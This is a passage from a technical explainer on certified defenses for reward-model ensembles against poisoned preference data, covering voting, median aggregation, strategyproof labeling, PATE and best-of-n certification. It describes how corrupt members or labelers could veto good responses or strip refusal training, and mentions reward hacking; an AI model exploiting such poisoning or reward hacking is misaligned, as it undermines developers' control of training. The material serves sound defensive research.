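when both leads are at least two. Once either is one or less, $f(i,j)$ is half the larger lead, rounded up. In the example the leads are 3 and 5, so $f(3,5) = 1 + \min\{f(2,3), f(1,4)\} = 1 + 2 = 3$. A computer can fill in a table of these values quickly and try every pair of rivals.

A run-off can also weaken a particular verdict. Suppose A gets nine votes, B six and C six, and all of B's voters prefer C to A. Under plain voting, A still wins if an attacker changes one member's vote. With a run-off, switching one member from B to C puts C in the second round, which it wins 12 to 9. On average, though, the run-off helped. Compared with plain voting, it let Rezaei and colleagues certify correct answers on up to 4.7 percentage points more of the test images for digits, 3.1 for CIFAR-10 and 3.2 for traffic signs. It required no extra training,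 but accuracy without an attack fell slightly because members that do poorly on an input now help decide it.

The run-off does not help when the ensemble chooses between two responses, because each member votes the same way in both rounds and a 17 to 4 vote stays 17 to 4. It could help when the ensemble picks the best of 32 candidate responses, where members' first choices may vary widely. It can help even more when the members are policies that vote on the next token. For one model in Ghitu and Wicker's tests, the share of first tokens certified against nine changes rose from about 10% to 42% with the run-off.

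### Finite Aggregation: shards that overlap in a fixed pattern

A developer can also strengthen the guarantee by letting shards overlap, even though one bad comparison then reaches several members. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*, showed that this can work if the developer fixes the pattern of overlap in advance and accounts for it when counting votes.

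If nine members train on disjoint shards and vote six to three for A, the margin is three, so the verdict withstands one changed member. To build the overlapping version, the developer uses a hash to split the same data into 27 smaller pieces, arranges 27 members in a circle, and gives each piece to three neighboring members. Each member then trains on three pieces, which is a ninth of the data, as before.

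Suppose that these members split in the same proportion, 18 to 9, and that their votes repeat the pattern A, A, B around the circle. Any three neighbors then include exactly one that already prefers B, so a bad comparison reaches three members but can switch only two of their votes from A to B.

| Pieces with a bad comparison | Votes for A | Votes for B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 | 9 |
| 1 | 16 | 11 |
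| 2 | 14 | 13 |
| 3 | 12 | 15 |

The verdict now withstands two bad comparisons, up from one with disjoint shards. The gain comes from knowing which members each piece reaches. The general rule by Gosch and colleagues uses only the fact that each comparison reaches three members. It would still guarantee only one, because a margin of nine withstands at most four changed members and two comparisons could change six.

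For the exact condition, suppose each piece goes to $d$ members. Of the members that use piece $j$, let $a_j$ vote for A and $b_j$ for a rival B. In the worst case all $d$ end up voting for B. Each former A voter costs A two votes of its lead over B, each member that already chose B costs nothing, and each member that chose a third option costs one. So one bad piece can shrink the lead by at most $d + a_j - b_j$. The verdict withstands $k$ added or removed comparisons if, for every rival B,

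$$\text{the sum of the } k \text{ largest values of } (d + a_j - b_j) \;\le\; n_A - n_B - t_B.$$

Because $d + a_j - b_j$ is never more than $2d$, overlap can't give a smaller guarantee than disjoint shards with the same vote shares, but it may not give a larger one. If the nine B voters in the example were next to each other on the circle, many pieces would reach three A voters. Two bad comparisons could then cut A's votes from 18 to 12, so the overlap would not improve the guarantee. Wang and colleagues choose the destinations pseudo-randomly instead of using neighbors, but the pattern has to stay fixed whatever the data contain.

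Unlike a run-off, overlap can strengthen a choice between two responses, as the example shows. But it multiplies the number of models to train by $d$, and each still trains on as much data as before. The best gains that Wang and colleagues found were 3.1 points on digits, 3.9 on CIFAR-10 and 4.8 on traffic signs, all with $d = 32$. On CIFAR-10 this meant training 1,600 networks instead of 50. With three to five times the original number of networks, the gain on CIFAR-10 was at most about one point and sometimes slightly negative.

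A developer with enough computing for that much training could instead keep the shards disjoint, train several models on each with different random seeds, and average their scores, so that each shard still casts one vote. Rezaei and colleagues credit this idea to an anonymous reviewer. On CIFAR-10 with 50 shards and 32 models per shard, this method with a run-off certified 47.6% of the test images as correct against 20 changes, compared with 22.0% for overlapping shards with a run-off and the same number of models. With 250 shards and 16 models per shard, the two methods performed about equally. Training several models per shard is also simpler, so it is the more attractive use of extra computing for reward models, although these tests were only on images.

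### Reading a certificate

A developer sees only the dataset that arrived, which an attacker may already have poisoned. The certificate is still valid because the proof compares two datasets that differ by at most $k$ items, and either could be the clean one. Suppose the developer counts 17 votes to 4 for A. If B had won on the clean data, A would have had at most ten votes, so an attacker would have had to change at least seven members' votes to produce 17. A would therefore also have won on the clean data if the attacker changed no more than six members' shards. An attacker who changed seven or more votes may have created the verdict, and the certificate then applies to a result the attacker chose. The developer therefore has to judge from outside evidence how many bad contributions the data could plausibly contain.

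Even within the budget, the certificate guarantees only that the poisoned comparisons did not change the ensemble's verdict, not that the verdict is correct. For example, 21 reward models that ignore their training data and always give the higher score to the alphabetically first response would vote 21 to 0 on every pair. Every verdict would get the largest certificate possible with 21 members, but about half would be wrong. A milder version could easily occur in practice, because all the members usually start from the same base model. If that model favors long answers, the members may agree for that reason, and the large margin would be weak evidence of what the annotators preferred.

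This is why Levine and Feizi counted only answers that were both certified and correct. By that measure, the alphabetical ensemble would score about 50% at every budget up to ten. A useful ensemble should start well above 50% and decline as the budget grows. To measure this score on preference data, a developer would need a separate set of comparisons from trusted people. Even a good ensemble would fall short of 100%, since trusted people also disagree with each other.

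Each certificate also covers only one input. An attacker who cannot reverse the 17-to-4 verdict may still be able to reverse any close one, and a single bad comparison can reverse an 11-to-10 vote by changing one of the eleven majority votes. But the attacker may be unable to reverse all the close verdicts at once. Suppose three members judge three pairs of responses, and A is the right answer each time.

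| | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | A | A | B |
| Pair 2 | B | A | A |
| Pair 3 | A | B | A |

One changed member can reverse any of these verdicts, so none is certified against even one bad comparison. But each member is in the majority on only two of the three pairs, so one bad comparison can reverse at most two verdicts and can't push the ensemble's accuracy below a third.

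The share of individually certified correct answers is therefore a safe but pessimistic estimate of accuracy under attack. If 90% of the verdicts on a test set are correct and each withstands six bad comparisons, accuracy stays at 90% or higher under any single attack of that size. The true figure may be higher, but it is harder to compute because the developer has to consider which members an attacker would corrupt to do the most damage over the whole test set. Wang and colleagues did this for attacks that add or remove one image. On CIFAR-10 with 50 disjoint shards, 67.9% of the test images were individually certified as correct, while the guaranteed accuracy over the whole test set was 68.8%.

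## Combining reward scores: mean, minimum or median

A vote among the ensemble's members only picks the better of two responses. Reinforcement learning also depends on how much better it is, because the policy's odds of producing one response over the other grow exponentially with the gap in their scores. The developer therefore has to combine the $m$ members' scores into one number. Splitting the data limits how many members an attacker can corrupt, but the damage from corrupted members depends on how the scores are combined.

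Suppose five reward models score responses A and B, and A leads B by 1.2, 0.9, 1.0, 0.7 and 1.1. An attacker who corrupts the first model can replace its 1.2 with any number. The trimmed mean in the table drops the highest and lowest scores and averages the other three.

| Scores | Mean | Minimum | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.98 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| First replaced by -20 | -3.26 | -20 | 0.87 | 0.9 |
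| First replaced by 20 | 4.74 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| First two replaced by -20 | -7.44 | -20 | -6.1 | 0.7 |
| First three replaced by -20 | -11.64 | -20 | -13.1 | -20 |

An attacker who controls one of the $m$ reward models can shift the mean score by any amount $c$ by changing that model's score by $mc$. *Reducing Certified Regression to Certified Classification for General Poisoning Attacks* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) describes this weakness using the breakdown point, the share of values an attacker must control to move a statistic without limit. The breakdown point is 0 for the mean and 50% for the median.

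A developer who prefers the mean can clip the scores. If every lead is limited to between -3 and 3, one corrupt member pulls the mean down only to 0.14, and A still wins. Two corrupt members pull the mean down to -0.64, while the median stays at 0.7.

### How far corrupt members can move the median

Put the clean scores in order, $z_{(1)} \le z_{(2)} \le \dots \le z_{(m)}$, and let $m = 2q+1$, so that the median is $z_{(q+1)}$. If an attacker changes at most $k \le q$ of the scores, then

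$$z_{(q+1-k)} \;\le\; \text{median after the attack} \;\le\; z_{(q+1+k)}.$$

This holds because at least $q+1+k$ of the clean scores are no higher than $z_{(q+1+k)}$. The attacker changes at most $k$ of them, so at least $q+1$ scores are still no higher than that value, and the median can't exceed it. Counting down from the highest score gives the lower limit in the same way. In the example, one corrupt member can move the median only between 0.9 and 1.1, two can move it only between 0.7 and 1.2, and three can move it anywhere.

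As with votes, the developer can also use the bound to infer the range of the clean median from the observed scores. Suppose the observed leads are -20, 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1. If at most one member is corrupt, the clean median was between 0.7 and 1.0, so it favored A. If two may be corrupt, it was between -20 and 1.1, so it could have favored either response. Counting votes gives the same answer in both cases, because the median of an odd number of leads is positive exactly when most of them are, and a 4-to-1 majority withstands only one changed vote.

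Hammoudeh and Lowd use this link to turn certificates for votes into certificates for numbers. If $v$ of the $m$ members score at or below a chosen threshold, the median also stays at or below it as long as the attacker corrupts no more than $v - (m+1)/2$ members. They also allow for some members taking more bad items to corrupt than others. If pushing the five leads below zero would take 4, 1, 6, 2 and 3 bad comparisons, the attacker needs $1+2+3 = 6$ to corrupt the three most vulnerable members, so the verdict withstands five bad comparisons instead of two.

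The bound limits how many ranks the median can shift, so how much the median lead can change depends on how closely the honest members agree. If the clean leads were -3, 0.2, 1.0, 2.5 and 6, one corrupt member could move the median anywhere from 0.2 to 2.5. Small shards make members noisier, which widens these gaps. Statisticians call the version of this idea that uses averages median-of-means, and its error rates are relevant to choosing the number of shards.

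The trimmed mean has a similar guarantee. If it drops the $t$ lowest and $t$ highest scores, and at most $k \le t$ members are corrupt, every score it keeps lies between the clean scores $k$ ranks below and $k$ ranks above its position. In the example with $t = 1$, one corrupt member can therefore move the trimmed mean only between 0.87 and 1.1. But a second corrupt member can put a score of -20 into the average, lowering the result to -6.1. Dropping two scores at each end would leave only the median.

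A developer who is sure that few members are corrupt may prefer to trim less, because averaging more scores reduces random error. With many members and normally distributed errors, the variance of the median is about 57% higher than that of the mean. This may matter little in practice. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) compared the mean, the median, the minimum and the mean minus one standard deviation in ensembles of five reward models, without any poisoning. The mean was usually the best or close to it, but the differences were generally small. Those members all trained on the same comparisons, so members trained on separate shards might differ more from one another.

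### The minimum blocks promotion but allows vetoes

Researchers have mostly studied the minimum as a remedy for reward hacking, where a policy finds responses that a reward model scores too highly. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) argues that a single member that doesn't overestimate a response is enough to keep its minimum score low. The same argument applies to poisoning. An attacker who wants a bad response to get a high score must corrupt every member that would otherwise score it low, which could be the whole ensemble.

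If the ensemble uses the minimum, one corrupt member can lower the score of a good response. For example, if an attacker wants the model to refuse questions about a medicine, that member can give every helpful answer a score of -20, and the combined score will be -20 however high the other members' scores are.

Because training depends on relative scores, a corrupt member can also promote a bad response under the minimum by giving good ones very low scores. Suppose every honest member gives a harmful response -1 and three good alternatives about 2. If a corrupt member gives all three alternatives -20, the harmful response has the highest minimum. Best-of-n selection would then pick it, even though the attacker never raised its score. This attack requires making the member score a whole class of good responses badly, which is probably harder than making it score one phrase highly.

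Softer versions of the minimum have the same weakness. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive several common rules from one formula for the combined score of the members' scores $r_1, \dots, r_m$:

$$\tilde r = -\beta \log\left(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^m e^{-r_i/\beta}\right).$$

A very large $\beta$ gives the mean, and a $\beta$ close to 0 gives the minimum. With $\beta = 1$, the clean leads combine to 0.96. Replacing the first lead with 20 raises the result only to 1.14, because a large lead adds almost nothing to the sum. Replacing it with -20 lowers the result to -18.4.

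For scores that follow a bell curve, the formula reduces to the mean minus $1/(2\beta)$ times the variance. In the example of five scores with one outlier, when the first lead is -20, the mean is -3.26 and the variance is about 88. With $\beta = 1$, the combined score is then about -47, far below that of any member. Changing the first lead to 20 instead also lowers the combined score, to about -32, because the penalty for disagreement is larger than the increase in the mean. Any corrupt member can therefore sharply lower the combined score by disagreeing in either direction.

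Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024) argue in *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* that using the minimum alone is too cautious and tends to produce mediocre results everywhere. They mix it with the score of one trusted "nominal" reward model. This may help with ordinary errors, but if the nominal model gives a lead of 1.0 and has a weight of 40%, a single score of -20 from another model still brings the mixture down to -11.6. The method also gives the nominal model a special role, so an attacker who corrupts it has much more influence.

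### Averaging the weights gives no bound

Instead of running five reward models, a developer can average their weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and run the one resulting model. This is cheaper and may do well in tests, but it is still a mean. Call the members' weights $w_1, \dots, w_m$ and suppose the attacker wants the average to equal some vector $w^*$. If the first member is corrupt, it only needs the weights

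$$w_1 = m\,w^* - (w_2 + \dots + w_m),$$

and the average is exactly $w^*$. Real training would rarely produce such weights, but under the worst-case assumption behind the certificates, one member determines the whole model.

For a linear scoring layer on shared, frozen features, averaging the weights gives the same result as averaging the scores, so the lead in the example falls to -3.26 again. Taking the median of each weight doesn't solve the problem for a deep network either. Each weight would stay within $k$ ranks of its clean median, but the score depends on all the weights together, and a network that combines weights from different members may not produce useful scores. The defense therefore has to take the median of the scores, which requires running every member on every response.

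### Putting the members' scores on one scale

The example used one response's lead over another because a single reward score has no fixed zero. The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on the difference between two responses' scores for the same prompt, so adding any constant $C(x)$ to all of a member's scores for prompt $x$ doesn't change its loss. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that the median and minimum of raw scores are therefore "meaningless" if members' constants differ.

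Suppose two members prefer A to B by one point and a third prefers B by one point. The first two happen to use constants of 10 and -10.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 11 | 10 |
| Member 2 | -9 | -10 |
| Member 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Median | 0 | 1 |

B gets the higher median although two of the three members prefer A, because the third member's scores are the middle ones for both A and B. An attacker could exploit this by adding a constant to a corrupt member's scores so that they fall between the other members' scores.

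Eisenstein and colleagues handle the constant during training by adding a small penalty on $(r(x,y^+) + r(x,y^-))^2$, which pulls the two scores in each comparison toward a sum of zero. Each member can apply the penalty using only its own shard, but the members' constants will be only roughly equal.

Subtracting the score of a reference response changes a member's score for response $y$ to $r_i(x,y) - r_i(x,y_{\text{ref}})$, which cancels the constant $C_i(x)$ exactly. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, used variations of "I can't answer that" as the reference for harmlessness. For helpfulness, they sampled 64 responses per prompt from the model before reinforcement learning and estimated the 85th percentile of their scores. The canned refusal suits a partitioned ensemble because it doesn't depend on the comparisons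 that an attacker may have poisoned. The percentile is riskier because they had fine-tuned the sampled model on the preferred responses in the helpfulness data. In a partitioned ensemble, a few poisoned comparisons could then shift every member's reference score, so the developer should sample from a model that never trained on the comparisons.

Wang and colleagues then passed the centered score through $\log \sigma(\cdot)$, which flattens high scores toward zero but leaves very low ones almost unchanged. A corrupt score of 20 becomes nearly 0, while -20 stays at -20. Averaging the transformed scores would therefore limit how far a corrupt score could raise a response's average, but a very low one could still pull the average down enough to veto the response.

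Members can also differ in scale. One that trained for longer may give gaps of 5 where another gives 0.5, so the size of a score depends as much on training as on the response. Dividing each member's scores by a standard deviation can correct this, but the standard deviation must be computed from that member's own scores. In the running example, the standard deviation across the five members rises from 0.19 on clean data to 9.4 after one lead becomes -20. Dividing by it would shrink the other four members' scores about fiftyfold, and one bad comparison would again affect the whole ensemble.

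*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) combines rewards for different goals, such as calling the right tool and using the right format, but normalizes each reward separately first. For each reward, it takes the scores of a group of responses to the same prompt, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation before adding the rewards together. A developer could normalize each ensemble member's scores in the same way and take the median instead of the sum.

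Normalizing each member's scores within a group of responses also limits how far a corrupt member can shift the mean. In a group of $G$ responses, a normalized score can't be further from zero than $(G-1)/\sqrt{G}$, which is about 2.5 for eight responses. One corrupt member out of five could then change a response's mean score by at most about one. The drawback is that when a member gives all eight responses nearly equal scores, normalization stretches those tiny differences to the same spread as large ones. Estimating each member's scale once, on a fixed set of prompts and responses that the attacker can't influence, avoids this problem but removes the limit.

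### When majority votes go in a circle

A developer might hope to avoid scores altogether and rank responses by majority vote, one pair at a time. With three or more responses, this may not give a ranking. Suppose three members give these normalized scores:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 2 | 1.2 | 0 |
| Member 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Member 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Median | 1 | 1.2 | 1 |

A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two votes to one. This is the Condorcet paradox, and it can occur without an attacker and even when every member's preferences are consistent. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that a reward model can represent a set of pairwise preferences exactly when they contain no such cycle. No single score can therefore reproduce these three results, because A would have to score higher than B, B higher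 than C, and C higher than A.

If three reward models ranked three responses at random, majority votes between pairs of responses would form a cycle about 5.6% of the time, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. Models trained on preferences from similar people should agree more often than random rankings would, but 32 candidates in best-of-n selection form 4,960 sets of three, so some cycles are likely.

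Median scores can never form a cycle, because they are numbers, but they sometimes contradict the majority. In the table, B has the highest median although two of the three members prefer A to B. A certificate based on the votes for A over B therefore doesn't establish which of them has the higher median score. To certify that, the developer can apply the rank bound to each response separately and check that the lowest possible median for one exceeds the highest possible median for the other. This test is stricter than necessary, because it allows the attacker to corrupt different members for each response.

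If B is the reference response, the problem disappears for that pair because every member, honest or corrupt, scores B at 0. A's median score is then the median lead from the running example.

### Pessimistic Median of MLEs

So far we have assumed the attacker can do anything, but many real annotators who distort their labels may want something specific, such as a model that shares their politics. The survey *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) treats annotators as strategic once they understand how a developer combines their answers, and points out that standard training can reward misreporting.

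*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a labeler who gains by lying. Two labelers judge responses by two features. The first cares only about feature 1 and the second only about feature 2. Response A has 0.5 points of each feature, and response B has 0.75 points of feature 1 and none of feature 2. If both labelers are honest, A has a total value of 1 and B of 0.75, so the developer picks A, which is worth 0.5 to the first labeler. But if the first labeler pretends to dislike feature 2 as strongly as the second likes it, feature 2 cancels out of the total and the developer picks B, which is worth 0.75 to the first labeler.

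A method is strategyproof if no labeler can gain by lying. Kleine Buening and colleagues propose Pessimistic Median of MLEs, which is approximately strategyproof under certain conditions. An MLE, or maximum likelihood estimate, is the result of ordinary Bradley-Terry training. The method trains one reward model on each labeler's data, so it is a partitioned ensemble with one member and one shard per labeler. Here $m$ is therefore the number of labelers (written $k$ in the original paper), and $s$ is the number of comparisons from each.

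The method assumes that a fixed function turns each prompt and response into $d$ features $\phi(x,y)$ and that labeler $i$ values a response at $\theta_i \cdot \phi(x,y)$, a weighted sum. It then takes four steps:

1. Fit the weights $\hat\theta_i$ to each labeler's comparisons separately.
2. Draw a confidence set $C_i$ around each estimate, an ellipsoid that contains the weights behind the labels with high probability. It shrinks roughly as $\sqrt{d/s}$ and is wide in directions on which the labeler's comparisons give little information.
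3. Choose one vector from each confidence set and take the median of each weight separately. Doing this for every possible choice gives a set $\mathcal{C}$ of plausible medians.
4. Choose the policy whose average reward is highest under the worst vector in $\mathcal{C}$:

$$\hat\pi = \arg\max_\pi \; \min_{\theta \in \mathcal{C}} \; \mathbb{E}_x\big[\theta \cdot \phi(x, \pi(x))\big].$$

Taking the median removes the incentive to exaggerate. If a labeler wants more of some feature and the median weight on it is already positive, reporting a larger weight has no meaningful effect. If the median is negative even though the labeler honestly reports a positive weight, most of the other labelers must oppose the feature, and reporting a larger weight won't make the median positive.

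This argument treats each feature separately, so it assumes that the policy can set the average level of every feature independently of the others. The average feature vectors that policies can reach then form a box, and the best policy depends only on the sign of each median weight. This assumption rarely holds for language. For example, a more detailed answer is usually longer.

Even under that assumption, the method is only approximately strategyproof, because estimation errors can flip the sign of a weight near zero. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the most that labeler $i$ can gain by lying is

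$$\text{const} \cdot \kappa_i \sqrt{\frac{d + \log(m/\delta)}{s}}.$$

The factor $\kappa_i$ is large when the labeler's comparisons barely test some feature that a policy could change a lot. Labelers can't influence it through their labels, because it depends only on the prompts and responses they receive. Quadrupling the number of comparisons per labeler halves the possible gain.

The proof also bounds how much worse the chosen policy is than the one with the highest welfare, meaning the average value to all labelers. Leaving out logarithms and constants, the loss is at most about

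$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{m}} + m\,\kappa^* \sqrt{\frac{d}{s}},$$

where $\kappa^*$ measures how well the comparisons cover the best policy. The first term is the price of using a median when the goal is an average. It shrinks with more labelers, provided that their weights are independent draws from a well-behaved distribution. The second comes from estimation error and grows with the number of labelers, so doubling $m$ takes four times as many comparisons from each labeler just to keep it constant.

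The bound guarantees very little at realistic sizes. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, compressed responses to 15 features to model 2,387 annotators. With those numbers, and with the constants and $\kappa^*$ taken as 1, the first term is about 0.08, but the second stays above 1 until each annotator has labeled about 85 million comparisons. The method may do much better than its bound, but the results are theoretical, so finding out would require tests on language models.

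### What exact strategyproofness costs

Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that, without the box assumption, an exactly strategyproof method can achieve as little as $1/m$ of the best possible welfare with $m$ labelers, or one twentieth with 20 labelers.

Suppose each of $m$ labelers has a favorite option worth 1 to that labeler and almost nothing to anyone else, while everyone values one compromise at 0.99. The compromise gives an average welfare of 0.99, and any favorite gives about $1/m$. A classical theorem on voting implies that an exactly strategyproof method must either follow one labeler, possibly chosen at random, or restrict itself to two options fixed in advance. Following one labeler means choosing that labeler's favorite, and two fixed options will usually leave out the compromise. More data doesn't help, because the result holds even when the developer knows every labeler's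 reported preferences perfectly.

Wojtowicz and colleagues show that when each decision is between two responses, settling it by a vote is exactly strategyproof, as long as an extra vote for a response never hurts it. Labelers gain nothing by exaggerating, because a vote doesn't record how strongly they prefer a response. The paper also examines random dictatorship, which follows one randomly chosen labeler, and finds that its worst-case welfare loss has no limit, because a majority with mild preferences can keep overruling a minority with intense ones. On four sets of human choices, from kidney allocation to chatbot responses, the loss was only a limited fraction of the best possible welfare. Cases where a mild majority overrules an intense minority at great loss may therefore be rare, but a vote that ignores intensity will still get some of them wrong.

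### Strategic labelers and arbitrary attackers

Strategyproofness limits how much a labeler can gain by lying instead of labeling honestly. It doesn't limit the harm a labeler can do, because a saboteur who truly prefers harmful answers can label honestly and still pull the model toward them.

The proofs also assume that a cheating labeler receives fixed prompts and responses and answers as if they had some consistent, false set of weights. They don't cover attackers who insert comparisons or flip a few chosen labels. The guarantee considers only one labeler's lie at a time, so it doesn't cover groups. Someone with 40 accounts could change the median in ways that would be impossible with one.

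The median inside the method does protect against arbitrary attackers. If $k$ labelers are corrupt, each median weight moves by at most $k$ ranks among the clean estimates, by the same proof as for scores. But a reward is the sum of many weighted features, and an attacker can shift all the weights at once. With 1,000 features between -1 and 1, a shift of 0.01 in each weight can change a response's score by 10 points.

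A defense against sabotage is therefore usually safer if each member computes its complete score and the ensemble takes a single median at the end. In the running example, one corrupt member can then lower A's lead from 1.0 to no less than 0.9, no matter how many features it uses. The drawback is that the per-feature argument for honesty no longer applies, so a labeler with ordinary motives may again benefit from a well-chosen lie.

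## Using the combined reward to train one policy

Running a partitioned ensemble takes a lot of compute because every member has to score every response. A developer may prefer to use the ensemble only to train one ordinary policy, which then answers users without it. But the certificates cover the ensemble's verdicts and don't automatically extend to a policy trained on them.

### From certified verdicts to a certified policy

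The ensemble must score many responses during training. In the larger of the two setups that Baumgärtner and colleagues tested, the policy wrote 32 candidates for each of about 39,000 prompts in each of three rounds, which amounts to about 3.7 million scores and 117,000 selections.

The guarantee does carry over to the trained policy in one special case. Suppose the starting policy is clean, the developer fixes all random seeds, training uses only the ensemble's selections, and every selection in the run withstands $k$ corrupt members. Without the attack, the ensemble would have made the same first selection, so the policy would have had the same weights after the first step and written the same responses for the second. The same reasoning applies to every later step, so the final policy is the one that clean data would have produced.

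A single uncertified selection breaks this chain. If an attack changes that selection, the policy's weights change slightly, the policy generates different responses, and the later certificates apply to responses it would not have generated without the attack. Even if 99.9% of the 117,000 selections were certified, 117 would not be. Ghitu and Wicker describe the same problem within a single response, where a certificate for one token assumes that all earlier tokens stay fixed. COPA, the partitioning method for offline reinforcement learning, handles this by following every possible branch. Even with only two possible outcomes each, 117 uncertified selections could produce $2^{117}$ branches. Training on scores is harder to certify because one corrupt member can usually move the median a little on every response.

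This worst case is too pessimistic in one respect. The attacker corrupts $k$ members before the policy's training starts, and the same members stay corrupt throughout, so the errors are not 117,000 independent attacks. Suppose three of 21 members are corrupt. They can reverse a clean vote of 13 to 8 only if all three belong to the majority. If majorities formed at random, any given three members would all be in the majority in about 22% of such votes. A clever attacker would choose the three more effectively, but still could not reverse every close vote. Certificates that cover many prompts at once use this limit.

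### Labeling trusted pairs by vote

A developer can avoid the chain of dependence by fixing all the questions in advance, as a list of prompts, each with two responses, that the attacker can't influence. The developer could write the prompts in-house and take the responses from a model that never trained on the comparisons. All $m$ members vote on each pair. The developer keeps the pairs with a vote margin of at least $2k+1$, labels the winning response as better, and trains one policy on these pairs with DPO, starting from a clean model.

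Every label that survives is the one the clean ensemble would have given. Let $M'$ be the observed margin in favor of response A, and $M$ the margin A would have had on clean data. Each corrupt member changes the margin by at most two, so

$$M \;\ge\; M' - 2k \;\ge\; (2k+1) - 2k \;=\; 1,$$

and A would have won the clean vote too. The argument applies to each pair separately, so it holds for a million pairs as well as for one.

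The attacker can still influence which pairs the developer keeps. With 21 members and $k=2$, the threshold is a margin of 5, or 13 votes to 8.

| Clean vote | Possible votes with two corrupt members | Without an attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 to 10 | 9–12 up to 13–8 | Dropped | Attacker can get it kept |
| 12 to 9 | 10–11 up to 14–7 | Dropped | Attacker can get it kept |
| 13 to 8 | 11–10 up to 15–6 | Kept | Attacker can get it dropped |
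| 14 to 7 | 12–9 up to 16–5 | Kept | Attacker can get it dropped |
| 15 to 6 | 13–8 up to 17–4 | Kept | Kept |

In general, only pairs with a clean margin of at least $4k+1$ are sure to stay. An attacker could remove pairs with smaller margins, including, for example, many in which a refusal beats dangerous medical advice. The policy would then learn less about refusing such requests, although no label would teach it to comply.

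Replacing the sharp cutoff with a gradual weight would reduce this influence. If a pair counts with weight $(M'-2k)/(m-2k)$, or zero when that is negative, two corrupt members out of 21 can change its weight by at most 4/17, or about 0.24, whereas with the cutoff they can change it from 0 to 1. Another option is to use the whole list without a filter. If every vote on it has a margin of at least $2k+1$, the labels and the policy are exactly the clean ones. But this is unlikely with thousands of pairs, because a few close votes are almost inevitable.

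Filtering also has a drawback when there is no attack. It removes the pairs on which the members disagree, so the policy learns mostly from easy cases.

### PATE and its privacy guarantee

Researchers had long trained single models on the combined output of several others, and privacy researchers adapted the idea to models trained on disjoint data. *Semi-supervised Knowledge Transfer for Deep Learning from Private Training Data* (Papernot, Abadi and colleagues, 2016) describes PATE (Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles), a method meant to let a model learn from sensitive records, such as medical histories, without revealing them. The developer trains "teacher" models on disjoint parts of the private data. The teachers vote on the labels of public data, and the developer adds random noise to the vote counts. The developer then trains a "student" model on the winning labels and releases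 only the student.

The student can be much more accurate than its teachers. In an ensemble of 250, the average teacher classified about 84% of handwritten digits correctly. A student that learned from 100 noisy labels and thousands of unlabeled images reached 98.0%, compared with 99.2% for a model trained directly on all the data. On photographs of house numbers, a student with 1,000 labels reached 90.7%, and the model trained on all the data reached 92.8%.

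Filtering by agreement also has a precedent in *Scalable Private Learning with PATE* (2018), where the teachers label only some examples. *DPlis* (2021) describes the rule as labeling an example only if the vote count for the leading option, after noise is added, passes a threshold. The 2018 paper also proposed skipping examples where the student is already confident and agrees with the teachers. That reduces privacy loss, but it would be risky against poisoning because each label would then affect which pairs get labeled later.

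PATE's guarantee is differential privacy. For any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one example, and any set $S$ of possible outcomes of training,

$$\Pr[\text{outcome on } D' \in S] \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\text{outcome on } D \in S] + \delta.$$

If $S$ is the set of all students with a certain planted behavior, the inequality also limits poisoning. *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* (2019) uses this to prove a limit on what an attacker can achieve by changing $k$ items. The limit is a guarantee about the finished model, which the margin filter does not provide.

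The limit is weak, however. Papernot and colleagues report $\varepsilon = 2.04$ and $\delta = 10^{-5}$ for the digit student, but that $\varepsilon$ depends on how strongly the teachers agreed, which poisoning can change. Their simpler bound, which holds however the teachers vote, gives an $\varepsilon$ of about 5.8. Under this bound, if clean training would produce the planted behavior with a probability of one in a million, one poisoned example could raise that to about 1 in 3,000, and two could raise it to about 11%. For three, the bound exceeds 100% and so provides no guarantee.

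Preference tuning would also need far more than 100 labels. With the same noise and 100,000 labels, the simple bound on $\varepsilon$ rises above 1,100. The guarantee comes entirely from the noise, so a developer who filters plain votes by margin doesn't get it. They have exact protection for each label, up to half the number of members, but no bound on the policy.

### Choosing among n responses at answering time

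A developer can also train the policy without the comparisons and use the ensemble only when a user asks a question. The policy writes $n$ responses, and the developer returns the one with the highest median score. The policy isn't trained on these scores, so errors don't build up and each answer can have its own certificate. The drawback is the computation needed for each question. With 21 ensemble members and 32 responses, the ensemble must compute 672 scores.

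The rank bound on the median shows when the choice is certified. With $m = 2q+1$ members, let $a_{(i)}$ and $b_{(i)}$ be the $i$-th lowest scores of responses A and B, after putting all members on one scale. A stays the winner under any attack on up to $k$ members if, for every other candidate B,

$$a_{(q+1-k)} \;>\; b_{(q+1+k)}.$$

Suppose five members score three candidates as follows.

| Response | Scores in order | Median | Range with one corrupt member | Range with two |
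|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.4, 2.2, 2.4, 2.5, 2.9 | 2.4 | 2.2 to 2.5 | 1.4 to 2.9 |
| B | 0.3, 1.2, 1.5, 1.8, 2.1 | 1.5 | 1.2 to 1.8 | 0.3 to 2.1 |
| C | -0.5, 0.4, 0.9, 1.6, 2.0 | 0.9 | 0.4 to 1.6 | -0.5 to 2.0 |

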